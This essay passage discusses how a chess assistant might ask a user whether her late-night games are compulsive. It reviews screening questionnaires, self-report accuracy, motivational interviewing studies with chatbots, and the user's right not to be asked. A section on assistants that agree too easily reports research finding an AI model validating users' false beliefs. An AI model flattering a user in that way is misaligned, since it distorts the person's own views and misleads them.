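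Finally, the assistant could promise never to treat Mara worse for admitting a problem than for keeping quiet. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, links pilots' low rates of disclosure partly to policies that treat disclosure as a liability. In Percheron and colleagues' survey, 54% of pilots said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that this wouldn't affect their careers. Another 15% said they still wouldn't, and the rest didn't answer. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but the difference is large.

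For Mara, the promise would have to rule out lectures as well as refusals, because many patients keep quiet to avoid being lectured. The promise would also make it safer to exaggerate a problem, which matters more if admitting one brings extra help. With chess, the assistant gives up very little by making the promise, since withholding analysis probably wouldn't work anyway. A casino would give up much more. If a gambler admitted to having lost control and then asked for a higher deposit limit, the casino could refuse only if it would also have refused a gambler who said nothing.

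## What only the user can say

If Mara knows that the assistant won't treat her worse for admitting a problem, it can ask her about the late games. By December it has plenty of evidence about what she does, but it still doesn't know four things about what she thinks. She could answer each in a sentence or two.

| What the assistant has seen | What it could ask | An answer that suggests compulsion | An answer that suggests endorsement |
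|---|---|---|---|
| She closed two chess accounts | Whose idea was that? | Hers, and nobody else minded the late games | Her partner's, and she only wanted the complaints to stop |
| She kept breaking her eleven o'clock rule | Does she still want to keep it? | Yes, and it annoys her that she doesn't | No, because her meetings now start at ten |
| She regretted several late nights | What does she wish she had done differently? | Stopped when she had planned to | Nothing, she was just tired |
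| She missed the late games at the cottage | Would she keep the desire for them if she could lose it? | No, she would be glad to be rid of it | Yes, looking forward to them is half the fun |

Mara has touched on some of this already, but only in passing, and at midnight she contradicted what she had said in the afternoon.

All four questions are about endorsement. Her answers about whether she can control her playing would be less reliable. In Hofmann and colleagues' study of everyday desires, people who tried to resist a desire they had rated irresistible usually succeeded.

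### Short questionnaires

Doctors have long used short sets of questions to find problem drinkers, so there is good evidence on how far to trust the answers. The CAGE questionnaire dates from 1970 and has four questions, which *Alcohol Misuse and Sexually Transmitted Infections* reproduces. They ask whether a person has ever:

- felt that they should cut down on their drinking
- felt annoyed when people criticized it
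- felt bad or guilty about it
- had a drink first thing in the morning to steady their nerves or get rid of a hangover

Two yes answers usually count as a positive result. None of the questions is about how much the person drinks. The first is close to a question about a second-order desire, and the third is close to one about regret.

*Psychometric properties of measures of substance use* pools 139 results and estimates that the CAGE alcohol questionnaire has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, for a likelihood ratio of 7. But its accuracy varies a lot between settings. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination summarizes a review of ten studies with 4,562 patients in primary care, outpatient clinics and hospital wards, in which sensitivity ranged from 46% to 92% and specificity from 62% to 95%. On hospital wards, CAGE caught more problem drinkers but also wrongly flagged more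 other patients. According to *The CAGE questionnaire for alcohol misuse*, CAGE has performed poorly with white women, pregnant women and college students.

CAGE is better at finding severe problems than milder ones. *Effectiveness of Treatment in General Medicine Patients With Drinking Problems* reports that it identified 74% of dependent drinkers but only 50% of people whose drinking was hazardous or harmful. Asking can also work better than a physical measurement. In the same comparison, a blood test identified fewer than half of either group and wrongly flagged more people than CAGE did.

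Because CAGE asks whether something has *ever* happened, someone who quit drinking ten years ago can still get the highest score. *Variations on the CAGE alcohol screening questionnaire* tested a version that asked only about the past year on American veterans. Sensitivity for current problems fell from 77% to 57%, but specificity rose from 59% to 82%, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result rose from about 1.9 to 3.2. Most keen chess players have probably felt at some point that they should play less, so an assistant would learn more by asking Mara how she feels now.

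The Lie/Bet questionnaire for gambling has two questions: whether a person has ever felt the need to bet more and more money, and whether they have ever had to lie to people important to them about their gambling (*Risk factors, physical and mental health burden*). A yes to either is a positive result. *The Lie/Bet Questionnaire for Screening Pathological Gamblers* (Johnson, Hamer and Nora, 1998) reports a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 91% in the first study. In a follow-up with 146 pathological gamblers and 277 other people, the figures were 100% and 85%.

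These results are surprisingly good, since the two questions are about escalation and deception, which the gaming disorder experts rated among the least useful criteria. The choice of participants probably explains part of the difference. The first study compared members of Gamblers Anonymous with employees of a veterans' medical center. The members had already admitted to a problem, and many of the employees may hardly have gambled at all. The questions could be much worse at telling a compulsive gambler from an enthusiastic one, which is the comparison that matters for Mara.

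Pathological gamblers also made up a third of the follow-up sample. *Validation of the Lie/Bet Screen for Pathological Gambling* (Götestam, Johansson and colleagues, 2004) tested the questions on 2,014 adults from Norway's general population, only 0.45% of whom had gambling problems by the full diagnostic criteria. If the questions were as accurate there as in the follow-up, only about 3% of the people they flagged would have a problem. Götestam and colleagues found high sensitivity and specificity, but a positive result was less trustworthy than a negative one.

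A single screening question can miss many of the people it is meant to identify. *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care‐related contexts* describes one asking whether people have had an issue with their gambling. It initially seemed to have a sensitivity of 92%, but a later assessment found a false negative rate of 79%. It may have missed people because it asked only about the past 12 months, or because they did not want to admit to a problem.

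Reluctance to admit a problem also affects the accuracy figures for CAGE. Researchers usually check its results against a diagnostic interview, which also relies on what the patient says. Someone who hides their drinking both times counts as a correct negative, so the true sensitivity is probably lower than the published one.

### Feeling addicted

Mara might also say she is addicted to chess, but people use the word loosely. One student interviewed for *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* called herself addicted to her smartphone because she constantly worried about keeping it charged.

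Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports a survey of 380 American Instagram users by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood. Of these users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. So at most one in nine of the users who felt addicted had those symptoms.

The 2% figure depends on how the researchers measured symptoms, and psychiatrists have no agreed diagnosis of social media addiction to check it against. The participants were 44 years old on average, and one of the experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) recommends repeating the study with teenagers and young adults. But Nautilus' *You’re Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) reports that people who called themselves addicted had more failed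 attempts to cut back, so they may have been describing use they didn't endorse, even if they weren't addicted.

Anderson and Wood then tested the effect of the word itself by randomly assigning 824 Instagram users to two groups. The first group considered the idea that their use might be addictive before answering questions about how much control they had. The other group answered the questions first. The first group reported less control and blamed themselves more. If the assistant asked Mara about her "chess addiction", it might make her feel less able to stop and then mistake her answer for evidence of impaired control.

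Moral disapproval can also make people feel addicted. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and colleagues use the term "moral incongruence" for doing something one believes is wrong, and have found that disapproval of pornography predicts feeling addicted to it. Someone who watches it twice a month and thinks it is a sin might feel addicted, while someone who watches it daily without objection might not. *Beyond time spent online* suggests that people may similarly judge their social media use by what others think, expert warnings, or their phones' screen time reports.

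Mara's parents taught her that games are for children, so if she says she feels addicted, she may mean that she can't stop, that she thinks she shouldn't play, or both. The assistant would do better to ask about the two separately.

### Reported and logged behavior

People can also be wrong about how much they do. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2023) compared how much money customers of an online casino said they had deposited in the past 30 days with the casino's records. Among the 639 gamblers in the analysis, the median estimate was €230 and the median deposit was €226.

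Individual answers were much less accurate than the medians suggest. 17.5% of estimates were exactly right, and about 26% were within 10% of the true amount. A quarter were too low by at least 37%, and another quarter were too high by at least 88%. People who had deposited more were more likely to underestimate. Those who guessed too low had deposited a median of €411, compared with €120 for those who were exactly right.

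Auer and colleagues started with 1,563 estimates, all from people who had deposited money. They removed everyone who said they had deposited nothing, which left 693. If the other 870 had stayed in, the median estimate would have been zero. Some of those 870 may have skipped the question. But the finding that gamblers estimate their deposits fairly accurately leaves out more than half of the people who used the tool.

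People can also understand the same question differently. Auer and colleagues describe a study in which participants read about a gambler who takes out $120, wins $60, loses $100 and goes home. When asked how much the gambler had spent, 64% said $40, 17% said $120 and a few said $160.

People's estimates of their own social media use are only moderately accurate. For *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026) collected screenshots of recorded use from 444 iPhone owners and found a correlation of 0.53 between recorded and reported use. The two measures covered somewhat different apps, which would lower the correlation. Chopra and colleagues conclude that there is no large reporting bias, but a correlation can't show this by itself, because it would be perfect even if everyone reported exactly half of their true use.

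If Mara has given the assistant access to her chess log, the assistant should ask her what she thinks of the hours she spends playing, since the log already shows how many there are.

### How to ask

Motivational interviewing is a counseling method for people who feel ambivalent about changing, in which the counselor draws out the client's own reasons rather than giving advice. Practitioners call arguments for changing "change talk" and arguments for staying the same "sustain talk". Some studies have found that a higher ratio of change talk to sustain talk predicts change. If Mara gives six reasons for stopping at eleven and one for playing on, she may be more likely to stop. But the assistant can't learn much from this ratio if it asked her only for reasons to stop.

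Chopra and colleagues tested how much the style of a conversation matters. They randomly assigned 2,719 British and American social media users to one of four conversations with an AI chatbot, which took about 14 minutes on average:

- The change-talk conversation asked about the downsides of social media and steered people away from defending their use.
- The balanced conversation gave equal weight to the pros and cons.
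- The advice conversation cited research, argued for cutting down, and pressed people to commit to a plan.
- The control conversation was about people's daily routines and didn't ask about social media.

The table compares the first three with the control conversation. Motivation is in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| | Change talk | Balanced | Advice |
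|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to cut down, right afterwards | +0.52 | +0.21 | +0.43 |
| Motivation to cut down, two weeks later | +0.15 | +0.07* | +0.16 |
| Amount people would pay for an app blocker | +$0.82 | +$0.15* | +$0.35* |
| Reported daily use, two weeks later | −11 minutes* | −12 minutes | −24 minutes |

In the control group, heavier users spent about three hours a day longer on social media than lighter users, but were only 0.24 standard deviations more motivated to cut down. The difference in motivation between the change-talk and balanced conversations was 0.31 standard deviations. So people's stated motivation depended more on how the chatbot asked than on whether they were heavy or light users.

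The balanced conversation is the best model for finding out what Mara thinks. People mentioned more advantages and more disadvantages of social media in it than in the other two. It had no significant effect on whether they said they wanted to cut down or thought they could. It wasn't perfectly neutral, though, because people who had just listed the advantages rated social media as better for their lives than the control group did.

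The advice conversation reduced reported use the most. It also helped people get closer to their own goals. Before the conversations, participants said how much time they would ideally spend on social media. Two weeks later, about 39% of the advice group reported spending at most half an hour more than their ideal, compared with 29% of the control group. This suggests that an assistant should first ask Mara a balanced question, and give her concrete advice only if she says she wants to stop.

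The assistant should ask in the afternoon, when she is less likely to be craving a game. It should avoid the word "addiction" and make clear that "I like it" is an acceptable answer, because otherwise she has a reason to hide what she thinks. It should also ask only once, and then leave it to her to bring the subject up again. For example, on a Saturday at three, after helping her with an opening, it could write:

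> You've told me that you love the late games and that you'd like to stop at eleven. How do you feel about them now? If you're happy with things as they are, that's fine, and I'll leave it there.

A leading version, sent at ten to one in the morning, might be:

> You've broken your eleven o'clock rule again. Don't you think this chess addiction is starting to hurt your work?

The second question includes a diagnosis and leaves out everything Mara likes about chess. She will probably give whatever answer gets her back to her game fastest. "You're just having fun, aren't you?" would be just as leading in the other direction.

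If she wants to talk, the assistant can then ask the four questions in the first table. Suppose she replies that closing the accounts was her own idea, that she still wants the eleven o'clock rule, and that she would gladly lose her desire for the late games but not for the early ones. That would be strong evidence that she doesn't endorse the late games, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is for her to stop.

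NICE, which writes health care guidelines for England, also came to favor plain questions. *Tools for identification and assessment of harmful gambling* (2023), a draft NICE review, found no applicable studies of short gambling questionnaires in general settings such as doctors' offices. NICE's committee doubted that the word "harm" reflects how people see their own gambling. The final guideline, as quoted in Pulse, a website for doctors, suggests asking people "Do you gamble?" or whether they are worried about their own or someone else's gambling.

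### Answers that the question creates

One objection to asking is that Mara may have no settled opinion until the assistant asks for one. This happened to Brown's lawyer, whose frustration with her career took shape when a colleague asked about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system designed to help people form opinions. In the study, 21 people judged whether a character in an apple-picking game was behaving respectfully. They first explained their verdicts on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features of the behavior they were relying on, suggested others, and asked whether those mattered too.

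A language model then used the whole dialogue to predict each participant's verdicts on new examples. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. The dialogue helped in both studies, but guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the second study was very small.

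Seven of the 21 people in the first study revised their feedback during the dialogue, and some said in interviews that the model's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect means. Blair and colleagues tested the system against verdicts that participants gave after the dialogue, so the study can't show whether the dialogue brought out what people already thought or changed their opinions and so made the new ones easier to predict.

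People often start to reflect because someone asked, so it isn't necessarily a problem if Mara forms her opinion while answering. It is a problem if the assistant supplies the opinion. The assistant can reduce this risk by letting her give her own reasons before it suggests any. It should also wait before treating her answer as settled, since the effect of the change-talk conversation on motivation shrank by about 70% in two weeks. If she brings up the eleven o'clock rule later without prompting, the assistant has better evidence that the opinion is her own.

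### Assistants that agree too easily

Another objection is that assistants tend to agree with users. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found conversations in which Claude validated false beliefs. Suppose Mara replies, "It's fine, everyone needs a hobby." If the assistant answers that chess is a wonderful hobby, it may turn a casual remark into a firm opinion. If she wrote instead that she was hopeless and the assistant sympathized, it could strengthen that opinion.

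Developers can change this behavior to some extent. Chopra and colleagues instructed the chatbot in their experiment's advice conversation to argue back, and participants noticed that it did. But arguing with Mara would also influence her answer. To learn what she thinks, the assistant should record what she says in her own words and ask what she means if her answer is unclear, without saying whether it agrees.

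### The right not to be asked

Mara came for help with an endgame, and she may feel that her evenings are none of the assistant's business. Even a tactful question reminds her that it has been keeping track. Doctors have more of an excuse to ask personal questions than the assistant, which Mara hasn't consulted about her health. NICE's committee says people are used to questions about smoking and alcohol, and expects questions about gambling to become just as routine, for example when someone registers with a doctor. NICE also recommends asking about gambling when people take medicines that may affect impulse control.

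Chopra and colleagues' results suggest that these conversations can be unpleasant. The advice conversation made people more irritated and upset than the change-talk and balanced ones. The change-talk conversation made people feel more encouraged and determined, but also somewhat more guilty and ashamed. The participants had signed up for a study, so Mara might react worse to an unexpected question from a chess helper.

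The assistant could ask for permission in advance, perhaps when she first lets it remember past conversations. Some people would agree without thinking, so she should be able to change her mind later. If she says she would rather not discuss her evenings, the assistant should go back to the endgame. It shouldn't treat her refusal as a sign of compulsion, because many contented players would also refuse.
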